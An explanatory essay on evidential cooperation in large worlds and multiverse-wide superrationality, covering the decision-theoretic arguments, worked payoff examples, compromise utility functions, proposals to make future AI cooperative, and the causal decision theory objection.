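# Chi Nguyen's explainer of evidential cooperation in large worlds and Caspar Oesterheld's multiverse-wide superrationality

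## Oesterheld's 2017 argument for cooperating across the multiverse

Multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR) is the proposal that people who care about what happens throughout a very large universe should give weight to the values of intelligent beings too far away ever to exchange a signal with them. The reason is that choosing to do so is evidence that some of those beings will choose likewise. Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), a paper of more than a hundred pages. The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the name Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred used when they explained it to newcomers in 2024.

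Oesterheld combines an idea from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, with one from cosmology. The first concerns how much a person can learn from their own choice about the choices of others who think like them. The second is that the universe probably holds a great many civilisations that can never interact. He regards each idea as a curiosity on its own, but thinks that together they change what an altruist ought to do.

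### Cooperating with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the textbook advice is to defect. But both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. The textbook advice is less clearly right if the other player is an exact copy of you in identical circumstances, because your copy will do whatever you do.

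Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by what it causes. Your cooperating does not cause your copy to cooperate, so a causal decision theorist defects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what you should expect to be true given that you do it. If you cooperate, you should expect your copy to cooperate too, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses the same case, with "psychological twins" in place of copies, and favours CDT. It describes cooperating as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does not cause it.

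Oesterheld sides against CDT, which many philosophers defend. He does not commit himself to EDT, since several other rivals of CDT also favour cooperating with a copy. His argument needs only the looser idea that you should cooperate because others who reason as you do will reach the same answer, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) compared this to long division. A schoolgirl who is about to divide 507 by 13 knows that a schoolboy in a distant county will get the same answer, even though her work has no effect on his.

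Hofstadter tested the idea in 1983 by writing to twenty friends. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and the cooperators he quotes had their own reasons (one had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector). Even bright friends who got the same letter did not all reason alike, and Oesterheld accepts that this is true of real people. He would not treat his own choice as determining theirs, and he uses perfect copies mainly to make the principle easy to see.

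### The donation game

His main example is a simplified version of Hofstadter's letter. Twenty players must each reply with C or D, without talking to one another. Sending C gives every other player $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. They learn from the letter that the organiser picked them because they think similarly about odd problems like this one.

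Each player gets $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates, since each then collects $2 from each of the 19 others. But D dominates, because switching from C to D adds $5 to your payoff whatever the other 19 do. Your payoff is highest, at $43, if you defect while everyone else cooperates, and lowest, at $0, if you cooperate while everyone else defects.

Among exact copies the choice is really between $38 and $5. How alike do the players have to be if they are not copies? Let q be the chance that any one of the others cooperates if you defect, and let q + p be that chance if you cooperate. Then p measures how much your own choice tells you about theirs, and the expected payoffs are:

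- for cooperating, 38 × (q + p) dollars;
- for defecting, 38 × q + 5 dollars.

The 38 × q appears in both lines and drops out, so it makes no difference how many of the others are going to cooperate anyway. Cooperating pays more when 38p exceeds 5, or when p exceeds 5/38 (about 0.13). The two camps disagree only about the value of p. A causal decision theorist counts only what her act brings about, so she in effect sets p to zero, and defecting always earns $5 more.

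The number of players also matters. With only one other player, cooperating could never bring in more than $2, but with a thousand others, p would only have to exceed 0.0025.

Knowing more about the other players can weaken the case for cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly and tells you, on your way to the postbox, that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so p falls sharply and the case for C disappears. If the postal worker tells everybody, everybody defects and ends up poorer. This is partly why Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth. They already know a good deal about one another, and they have ordinary reasons to cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly. Superrationality applies better to strangers about whom one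 knows almost nothing, provided there are enough of them.

### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies a universe large enough to contain very many agents. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics counts, but the argument doesn't require parallel worlds. A single universe that extends forever in space also counts, and is probably the least exotic of the options he lists.

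The donation game carries over only if some of these distant agents make decisions that correlate with ours, they want different things from us, and each side can sometimes help the other while giving up little. Agents who can never meet can still help each other, because an agent can care about what happens in places it will never see, and whoever lives there can act on its wishes. Oesterheld gives the example of a person who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can gain 1 unit by her own values by reducing it a bit further, or produce 100 units for distant agents who also value happiness, art and science. Someone elsewhere cares about art and interesting things, and lives in a world that is full of both but also full of misery she could relieve with little sacrifice. If the two reason alike, the first has reason to expect that if she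 helps, the second will too, and each will gain far more than she gives up.

Oesterheld expects agents who reason alike to want different things, because a decision theory concerns how to pursue goals and leaves open which goals to have. Twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture would have exactly the same reason to send C as people playing for dollars. He also points to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but differ significantly in their values. Their example shows that the combination is possible, but not how strong the correlation is between people with different values. The worry that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves starts from this open question.

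Oesterheld expects most agents' choices not to correlate with ours, and most of the correlations that do exist to be weak. Many agents probably know nothing of superrationality, and he is willing to assume that 99.99 per cent of them make choices that don't correlate with ours at all. He thinks the number of remaining agents makes up for this. If a billion agents correlate with us, and our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

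### How much weight other values get

To see how far this goes, Oesterheld works through an idealised case. There are n agents whose decisions correlate perfectly. Each can either produce b_u units of value by her own lights, or produce b_other units for each of k other agents picked at random. If you choose the first option then so does everyone, and you end up with b_u. If you choose the second then so does everyone, and each of the n agents has a k/n chance of picking you. Your expected total is n × (k/n) × b_other, which is just k × b_other. So you should help the others whenever

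k × b_other > b_u.

With k = 1, you should help a random stranger's values whenever you can do even slightly more for them than for your own. The sum excludes agents who will defect.

Oesterheld makes several assumptions that he rightly calls unrealistic. He assumes that all the agents face the same decision, that their decisions are perfectly correlated, and that helping one agent is, on average, neutral for the others. He also assumes that everyone's values can benefit equally from what happens elsewhere, and that units of value can be compared between agents.

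The argument relies on perfect correlation more than it may seem to. Suppose that your choosing to help raises each other agent's chance of helping by only p. You then gain about p × k × b_other and still give up b_u, however large n is. More agents give more help, but more agents also share it, so the ten million extra cooperators are not enough by themselves to make cooperation worthwhile. Their number matters if many agents hold each set of values, because a favour to those values then benefits everyone who holds them, and the b_u that you personally give up becomes negligible. You then compare the gain from agents with other values, who now do more for yours, with the loss from agents who share your values, who now do less for those values. If your choice is equally good evidence about both groups, p cancels and weak correlations are enough. Treutlein (2023) builds a formal model along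 these lines in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He finds that when there are many agents, one can ignore what an agent achieves for itself in its own universe, and that whether it gains from a compromise depends on how common it believes the other kinds of agent to be.

### The compromise utility function

Real situations are asymmetric, which raises a different problem. Oesterheld illustrates it with three players who own cakes, cannot communicate, and make strongly correlated decisions. The table shows how much each player values her own holdings before any exchange and after one possible exchange.

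| Player | Taste | Starts with | Worth to her | Could end with | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vanilla counts double | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| 2 | Strawberry counts fourfold | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
| 3 | No preference | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

Everyone gains from this exchange, but infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off, so it is unclear how much vanilla player 1 should expect in return for sending player 2 a strawberry cake. "The others will do the same as me" had a clear meaning in the donation game, but it is hard to say what it means here, because the players hold different cakes and have different tastes.

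Oesterheld's way out is to move the decision up a level. Instead of asking which cake to send, each player asks what she and all the others should be trying to maximise. That question looks much the same from every seat, so it is easier to believe that similar minds will answer it alike. The answer is a compromise utility function, U, which each of them then maximises in her own part of the universe. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them.) He asks very little of U: if every player likes one gamble at least as much as another, U must not rank it lower. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that this is enough to fix the form of U, up to a change of scale, as a weighted sum of the players' own utility functions:

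U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ, with no weight below zero.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. You could even put all the weight on your own values, which would mean no compromise at all. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights because biased ones make agents miss gains from trade. Suppose that two agents in matching positions each count their own values double, and each can either take 10 for herself or give 15 to the other. Both refuse to give, since 15 is less than twice 10, and both finish with 10 when they could have had 15. They would therefore have good reason to keep bargaining until no bias remained.

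Giving every utility function equal weight would not be impartial, because utility functions have no natural scale. Writing Player 2's utilities as 400 for strawberry and 100 for vanilla, instead of 4 and 1, describes the same tastes but would make them outweigh everyone else's in an unweighted sum. Rescaling each function to run from 0 to 1 does not help much. A millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms would spend half her resources on his wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld therefore proposes choosing the weights so that everyone expects to gain equally from the compromise. He admits that this leaves open what the gains are measured against, and that in the cake example, once the players know who owns what, no choice of weights reliably benefits all three.

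Oesterheld also acknowledges that he has no formal proof that every biased compromise wastes possible gains, though he is "moderately confident" of it, and that he did not formally justify his claim that a single shared function yields the largest gains. Treutlein later closed much of this gap. In his model, the cooperators can reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, which rules out each agent favouring herself. This result does not determine which weights to use. Oesterheld thought the most promising method was to equalise the variance of everyone's utilities. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than with no compromise at all, and he would draw the weights from bargaining theory instead. However, under the bargaining solution he prefers, a subgroup can sometimes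 do better by breaking away.

Additive utilities make it easier for the agents to carry out U once they have settled on it. Utilities are additive when each agent's total is a sum of separate contributions, one from what each agent does in its own region. U is then also a sum of regional parts, and each agent can maximise the part it controls without knowing what the others are doing. For example, the values of someone who wants as much total happiness as possible across the universe are additive, but those of someone who cares about average happiness are not. Wanting a certain theorem proved at least once, somewhere, is not additive either, because the value of another proof depends on whether someone else has already proved it.

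### Whom to help

Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation, unlike ordinary cooperation, does not require that the agents you help be able to help you. He illustrates this with a donation ladder, in which a long line of players each choose between taking $2 and giving $5 to the next player. No player can repay the one before her. But a player who doesn't know her place in the line very probably has someone before her who is in the same position and thinks as she does. If she gives, that is evidence that she will receive $5, whereas defecting gets her only $2. By the same argument, we should help agents in the universe at large who can do nothing for us, because doing so is evidence that others, whom we may be unable to help, are doing something for our values.

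If the players on the ladder know their positions, player 1 defects because there is no predecessor whose cooperation they could hope for. Player 2 can work this out and defects too, and so on down the ladder. Oesterheld's remedy is updatelessness, which means acting on the policy one would have committed to before learning certain facts, such as one's position on the ladder. Players who all reasoned this way would still cooperate.

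A player can't expect to profit by making an exception for himself. Suppose a player called Dennis adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reasons for favouring Dennis are reasons only for him, so his reasoning suggests only that another player, Dana, is making a similar exception for herself.

For the same reason, Oesterheld is wary of excluding anyone from the compromise except agents who do not themselves cooperate superrationally. Excluding them has no downside, because every cooperator knows that this rule will never exclude her. Adopting any narrower rule is evidence that others are adopting narrow rules too. Exclusion is also a matter of degree. In a two-player case where each player matches the other's choice 80 per cent of the time, your cooperating raises the chance that the other cooperates from 0.2 to 0.8, so helping is worthwhile only if the other player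 gains more than 1/0.6, or 5/3, times what you lose.

Besides being superrational, a partner must care about the state of the world, not just her own acts or state of mind, and about regions where other cooperators live. Someone must be able to find out roughly what she values and have the power to promote it. Cooperation must also offer something to gain. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe, have no deal to make, because every ton one of them uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own.

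### What Oesterheld advises

Nobody can write down the utility functions of distant civilisations, so in practice the compromise has to rely on rough guesses and a sense of fairness. Oesterheld's recommendations are tentative, and most of them promote things that agents with many different values could welcome.

One is to promote causal cooperation here on Earth, even between parties one does not care about. Suppose two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both groups' values are equally common across the universe, a superrational bystander should count the total payoff, which is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. She therefore has a reason to persuade either group to cooperate, even if she shares neither group's values.

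Oesterheld also favours moral pluralism. He considers most carefully worked-out ethical views narrow compared with U, including his own mainly utilitarian one. Campaigning to make one's society care more about a favoured value therefore looks self-defeating, since it is evidence that people with the opposite leaning are campaigning just as hard elsewhere. He recommends moral reflection with less confidence. Many agents would presumably want people to think harder about ethics, but he suspects that some want this only because they expect it to favour their own views.

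Oesterheld rates making AI systems reason well about decision theory among the most promising interventions. This matters a great deal if future AI systems will shape much of what happens in our part of the universe and understand other agents far better than we do. He prefers a system that could work out the compromise by itself, correct our mistakes about it, and stop using resources on distant agents if it discovered that there were none. Building the compromise in directly would be riskier, because if MSR were mistaken, an AI that served alien values would be much worse than one that served only ours. The goals that people give the AI would matter as much as before. If m equally powerful civilisations took part in the compromise, each one's values would have a 1/m share in what m different AIs pursue, which adds up to the same influence as full control of one AI.

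## The change of name and the 2024 explainer

The name changed from multiverse-wide superrationality to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) some time between August 2018 and early 2022. On 14 August 2018 Treutlein was still asking for input on "multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)", in a post listed on LessWrong's topic page *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*. By early 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering from advanced AI, was using the new name. Two of its researchers planned to study ECL that year, according to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Treutlein's paper does not narrow the dates, because he first wrote it in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2023. CLR's *Overview* (2017), a reading list the group has kept adding to, has "MSR" or "multiverse-wide" in titles from 2017 and 2018 and "ECL" in titles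 from 2023 onwards. According to the current version, CLR no longer counts ECL among its research priorities.

Nobody seems to have published a reason for the change. Treutlein gives the old name in a footnote without explaining the change, so any reasons have to be inferred from the names themselves. "Multiverse" suggests parallel universes, which Oesterheld's argument doesn't require, so "large worlds" is closer to what he meant. "Superrationality" suggests that rational thinkers who face the same problem will all reach the same answer. "Evidential cooperation" better suits agents who are only somewhat alike, because one agent's choice can be weak or strong evidence about another's.

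The word "evidential" has the drawback of sounding like a commitment to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld avoided that commitment, and so do Nguyen and Aldred in their companion FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024). They mention updatelessness, superrationality and functional decision theory as other routes to the same conclusion. They are less sure about functional decision theory, which is based on logical connections between agents' choices, because it has no clear formal statement and may not extend from exact copies to near-copies.

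### Nguyen and Aldred's introduction

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) explains ECL to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Nguyen and Aldred posted it on 24 February 2024 and the FAQ a few days later. Akash Wasil was a third author on a review draft, *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, but not on the published version. Nguyen had been on CLR's board and a manager of its grant fund.

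They credit Oesterheld with introducing the idea and call his paper "the best (although lengthy) resource on the topic", though they warn that its section on interventions is a little out of date. Oesterheld also commented on their drafts. They wanted to recommend critiques of ECL too, but knew of no public ones.

Their main new term is acausal influence, which is how much your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses likewise, without causing it. They describe a series of agents who are less and less like you: a copy of you who differs only in having been handed shoes of another colour, a copy made a year ago, an identical twin, a random human and a random intelligent being, which might be an AI. Your influence presumably weakens along the series. It also depends on the decision, so you might have a lot of influence over someone's choice in a prisoner's dilemma and none over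 what they eat for lunch.

### A million agents

Nguyen and Aldred use a numerical example to show when cooperating is better than defecting. Of 1,000,000 agents, 10,000 (including you) have exactly your values, and the other 990,000 want things you neither like nor dislike. You might want a utopia while they want paperclips. Each agent can defect, which produces $1 for her own values, or cooperate, which produces $3 split evenly among all the agents. Your choice raises the probability that each other agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if she shares your values and by 0.001 if she doesn't.

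If you defect, your values gain your own $1 and about $20 from like-minded agents who also defect. If you cooperate, only 3 cents of your $3, or 1 per cent, reaches agents with your values. But every other agent who cooperates also sends them 3 cents, and you influence a lot of those agents. The last column of the table gives the result if your influence on agents with other values is 0.0005 instead of 0.001.

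| Who provides the money | You defect | You cooperate | You cooperate, with influence on others halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 | $14.85 |
| Total, roughly | $21 | $30 | $15 |

Cooperating wins by about $9 on the original numbers, and loses by about $6 when the influence on others is halved. To find the break-even point, let s be your influence on each agent with the same values and d your influence on each agent with different values. Leaving out your own contribution, which is small in a large population, your values gain:

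- 10,000 × s dollars if you defect;
- 0.03 × (10,000 × s + 990,000 × d) dollars if you cooperate.

Cooperating pays more when 29,700 × d exceeds 9,700 × s, or when the influence ratio, d/s, is above about 0.33. The ratio was 0.5 in the original example and 0.25 after the cut. The threshold is about one third because cooperating triples the money. If cooperating multiplied the money by G, and few agents shared your values, the ratio would have to exceed roughly 1/G.

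Nguyen and Aldred argue that cooperating can be worthwhile even if you have only a tiny influence on each distant agent, which many people doubt at first. A tiny influence also shrinks the gains from defecting, because those gains too come almost entirely from other agents. If you divide both influences by ten, cooperating still wins, though only by $3.06 to $3.00. If you divide them by a hundred, defecting wins by about $1.20 to $0.33, because the dollar you are certain to get by defecting is now most of the total. But if the population is also a thousand times larger, cooperating wins again, by about $303 to $201, because in a large enough population only the ratio of the two influences matters.

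### What the ratio adds to Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld's idealised calculation assumed perfect correlation, which makes the influence ratio 1, so any G above 1 was enough. With a ratio of one half, you would have to be able to do twice as much for other values as for your own, and with a ratio of one tenth, ten times as much. Separating the two influences in the calculation makes this condition explicit.

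In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Lukas Finnveden had reached a similar result for agents in unequal positions. He imagines Alice, who wants only paperclips, and Bob, who wants only staples and lives in another part of the universe. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, so she can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up. Bob pays $6 to make either, so he can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. A deal can benefit both only if the product of the two influences and the two exchange rates exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1, or 0.06, so no such deal is possible.

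Finnveden then adds a huge number of agents like Alice and a huge number like Bob. Each agent has an influence of 0.2 on others of its own kind and still 0.1 on the other kind. Most of the loss to Alice's values now comes from what the other Alices give up, and her influence on them is only 0.2. So each side's 0.1 is divided by 0.2, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 6, or 1.5. This makes a deal possible, although nobody's influence on the other kind has increased. If both sides had the same influence ratio and could help each other equally well, Finnveden's condition would reduce to the 1/G rule.

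Nguyen and Aldred's agents all have the same two options, so they never have to work out how much to give. Agents with different options do, and the explainer mostly refers readers to Oesterheld's compromise utility function and to Finnveden for that problem. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. Both expect to gain if the deal has Bob send between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents, but the two can't talk, so they would have to settle on the same figure independently.

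Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem, and one of his open questions is what the agents would do if there were no compromise. Most obviously, each would pursue her own values, but in ordinary bargaining people can also improve their position by threatening to do something worse. Treutlein thinks that coercion should not matter in ECL, since nobody makes explicit threats, but he doesn't rule it out. He also shows that cooperation can be stable in the sense required for ECL, which is called a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's action is the best one given what it tells her about the others' actions, and mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be one.

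### Limits of the example

Nguyen and Aldred admit that their conclusions depend partly on how they set up the example. If more agents share your values, cooperating becomes easier to justify, because more of the shared money comes back to those values. Once more than a third of all agents share them, more than $1 of your $3 comes back, and even a causal decision theorist would cooperate. In other models the effect is the opposite, because agents have more to offer each other when their values are more varied. Treutlein works through a case with two kinds of agent, each with diminishing returns from pursuing its own goals. The gains from trade shrink as each kind comes to believe the other is rarer, and disappear when everyone expects to meet only their own kind.

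Another limit is that the example gives you the same influence over small groups as over everyone else. With the example's numbers, a value system held by fewer than about 1,000 agents does better if its adherents defect, because so little of the shared money reaches it. Those agents are not in your position, so your cooperation should be only weak evidence of what they will do. Nguyen and colleagues had dealt with this in the draft by noting that everyone faces the same situation if all value systems have equally many adherents and are neutral towards one another.

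The agents who could help you most may also be the ones you influence least. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and with goals its makers did not intend, might have enormous resources but reason differently from you. Close copies of you in other branches of a quantum multiverse would be much easier to influence, but they probably share most of your values already and would have less power. Nguyen and Aldred describe the size of the ratio as highly contested and take no joint position on it, though Nguyen believes it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

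### Three agents in a circle

In the example with a million agents, everyone who cooperates helps everyone else. Nguyen and Aldred use a smaller example to show that this isn't necessary. Agent A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. The agents know that they make decisions in very similar ways. They might be three copies of one language model with almost identical prompts.

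A cannot help C, the only agent who can help her. They also give by different actions, A by clapping her hands and C by stamping a wheel. But A can describe her choice as keeping money or giving it, and she can expect C to see the choice the same way. If A gives, C probably gives too, and A ends up with $7 instead of $1. If all three give, B ends up with $4 instead of $1 and C with $5 instead of $2.

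This is Oesterheld's argument from the donation ladder, except that a circle has no first player whose defection could make cooperation unravel. A, B and C therefore have a reason to give even if they know their exact positions in the circle. This means the example doesn't depend on updatelessness, but it doesn't cover agents whom nobody can help.

Influence can also run in a circle. In their FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred suppose that Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice, with no influence in the other direction. They tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie, although Bob is the one she influences. If she helps the agent who influences her, that is evidence that Bob will help the agent who influences him, namely Alice.

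Real civilisations will have far more varied options than giving or keeping money. Nguyen and Aldred therefore suggest that each civilisation faces one very abstract choice of whether to commit to cooperating with others who practise ECL. This serves the same purpose as Oesterheld's move from choosing cakes to choosing a shared goal. Critics dispute whether choices this abstract would be correlated.

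### Making AI cooperative

Nguyen and Aldred think the main practical implication of ECL is that making artificial general intelligence (AGI) cooperative towards other value systems may be important, even if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. Nobody knows exactly which distant agents practise ECL or what they want, but an AI that is willing to cooperate could benefit many of them. Agents who think about ECL probably want things like more resources and more opportunities to trade, whatever else they value.

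Oesterheld had already recommended work on AI's decision theory, alongside moral pluralism and cooperation on Earth. Nguyen and Aldred still recommend moral pluralism, but they put AI first and give more attention to what happens if alignment fails. A civilisation that loses control of its AI could still have made that AI a good partner for other civilisations. Trying to do so gives it evidence that others are trying too, and it benefits from those that succeed. The attempt has to be sincere, because a half-hearted one is evidence that others are making half-hearted attempts.

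In the FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred also explain why it might be a mistake to leave this to future generations. People might build a misaligned AGI first, or the people in charge of an aligned one might not want it to consider ECL. Even an AI with the right values might make serious mistakes when it starts reasoning about such an unfamiliar subject. These concerns matter less if future people and AIs would reach the same view of ECL whatever anyone does now. They also acknowledge that work on ECL could take effort away from alignment.

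They have few concrete proposals. In a discussion below the FAQ, Nguyen gives a lack of exciting ideas for interventions as one reason for not being "all in" on the agenda. One of Nguyen's suggestions is to test how AI models' views on decision theory change with training and size. Another is to make it more likely that a misaligned AI would have diminishing returns from its own goals, so that it would lose little by giving some of its resources to others.

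### How much ECL might matter

Nguyen and Aldred report three estimates of ECL's importance, which measure different things. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to help civilisations with a variety of values, relative to promoting one's own values. The estimate doesn't cover how valuable such help is in total, or how it compares with work on alignment.

Finnveden (2023), in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, starts from how much a random civilisation's values overlap with ours. He thinks there is a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations might share, and a two-thirds chance of complex ones, with an overlap of 10 per cent. The average overlap is then about 18 per cent. So even without ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth 18 per cent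 as much to him as the same benefit to his own values. For the influence ratio he guesses one third, while saying that he feels "pretty clueless" about it. ECL then multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

1 + (0.82 / 0.18) × (1/3),

or about 2.5. He calls his inputs "terrible" and gives the wider range because he expects that more thought would change them. The calculation leaves out civilisations run by misaligned AI, but he doubts that including them would more than double the result. His guess of one third is also almost exactly the break-even ratio in Nguyen and Aldred's example, where cooperating would then be close to a toss-up.

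Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared ECL with alignment in emails quoted in Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ. His "wild guess" was that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20 per cent as good as building an aligned one, and perhaps 20 per cent as tractable. He estimated that being told the answers to the open questions about ECL would be worth 5 to 10 per cent as much as being told the answers to those about alignment. He later added that both 20 per cent figures seemed too low, but the FAQ gives no revised overall figure.

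In conversation, Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL is about as good for his own values as ignoring ECL and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. In this comparison, the agents who share his values and whose decisions he strongly influences also have their resources multiplied.

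## The objection from causal decision theory

A causal decision theorist rejects ECL regardless of the size of the influence ratio. In Nguyen and Aldred's example with a million agents, your own act gives your values $1 if you defect and 3 cents if you cooperate. You have no effect on what the other 999,999 agents do, since some may have chosen a billion years ago and no signal from you will ever reach the rest. However many of them cooperate, your values end up 97 cents better off if you defect, so defecting dominates, just as D does in Hofstadter's letter. A larger universe with the same mix of values makes no difference, because cooperating still costs your values 97 cents.

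The causalist can accept everything Oesterheld says about correlation. She agrees that, in the example, people who cooperate should expect about $30 for their values and people who defect about $21. But she regards this difference as news about what the others were going to do anyway, so she won't pay 97 cents to cooperate. Sidney Nagel, who defected in Hofstadter's experiment, reasoned in much the same way. He wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the decision, but he couldn't justify cooperating because his choice would not affect anyone else's.

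No experiment can settle the dispute over causal decision theory. Oesterheld concedes that if you cooperate with an exact copy of yourself and win money, a causal decision theorist will answer that your copy would have cooperated whatever you did, and that you would have won more by defecting.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually argue about this using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. An extremely accurate predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

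CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the one. EDT recommends taking one, because you should then expect to find the million. If the being's predictions are right with probability r, taking one box yields r × $1,000,000 on average and taking both yields $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher average payoff whenever r is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

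David Bourget and David Chalmers put the problem to professional philosophers in their 2009 PhilPapers survey. About 30 per cent favoured two boxes and 20 per cent one. In the 2020 survey, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered favoured two boxes, 31 per cent favoured one, and the rest gave some other answer. The two surveys don't reliably show a trend, because the second covered a different population. Specialists lean much further towards CDT. According to the blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21 per cent chose one.

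Newcomb's problem is roughly equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, as the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979. Oesterheld infers that most philosophers reject superrationality, but the surveys show a two-boxing majority only among decision theorists. Among philosophers in general, two-boxers outnumber one-boxers but are not a majority.

Nguyen and Aldred credit Sylvester Kollin with most of the case against CDT in their FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. Kollin starts by pointing out that one-boxers get richer. Even a causalist expects to leave with about $1,000 while one-boxers leave with $1 million, and knowingly choosing the worse option looks irrational.

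James Joyce, one of CDT's leading defenders, replies that CDT makes the best of the agent's situation, given whatever the opaque box contains, and that EDT does not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also accepts that one-boxers end up richer but still calls them irrational. In his view, the predictor has rewarded them for being irrational, and each of them would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reject CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), but they admit that the argument that one-boxers end up richer has not decided the debate, because for any decision theory one can invent a problem that pays people for following a different one.

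### Committing in advance

Oesterheld offers causal decision theorists a reason to cooperate in some cases. Suppose an infallible being tells you that it will copy you atom by atom tonight, and that tomorrow you will play the donation game against 19 of your copies for a thousand times the usual stakes. If you all follow CDT tomorrow, you all defect and you get $5,000. But what you do today affects your copies, so if you can hypnotise yourself today into cooperating tomorrow, they will cooperate too, and you will get $38,000. CDT therefore recommends the hypnosis. It also recommends committing more generally to act from now on as you would today have committed yourself to act.

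The commitment works only on agents whose decisions it can cause. Distant aliens are not copies of your future self, so CDT gives you no reason to commit to cooperating with them. Oesterheld sees one exception, which depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If that interpretation is right, the universe constantly splits into branches, which creates near-copies of you. A commitment you make today influences all the near-copies that split off later, and you also have causal reasons to make it bind you tomorrow and in thirty years. A causal decision theorist would then cooperate with a large number of agents.

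This conclusion is much weaker than Oesterheld's main one. It depends on a disputed interpretation of physics and covers only your near-copies, not other species or their AIs. Those near-copies would have little to trade with you until their values had drifted from yours.

Oesterheld takes the willingness to commit as a sign that CDT is flawed by its own standards. Causalists can fairly deny this, because committing has an effect before the copying but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer later accepted that defence and noted that EDT is inconsistent in a similar way. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay beforehand to commit herself to taking only one, but without that commitment she would take both once she saw what was inside.

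### The Adversarial Offer

A stronger argument against CDT would be a case in which causalists lose money they could have kept. Kollin's second argument, which he takes from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is such a case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer knows that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

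If she predicted that he would buy the first box, only the second contains money, and vice versa. If she predicted that he would buy neither, both do. At least one box therefore always contains $3. A causal decision theorist estimates the chance of money in each box without counting his own choice as evidence, so his two estimates must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. That box seems to be worth

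0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more to him, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT recommends walking away, which would have lost him nothing. As soon as he has paid, even he has to agree with the seller that his box is probably empty.

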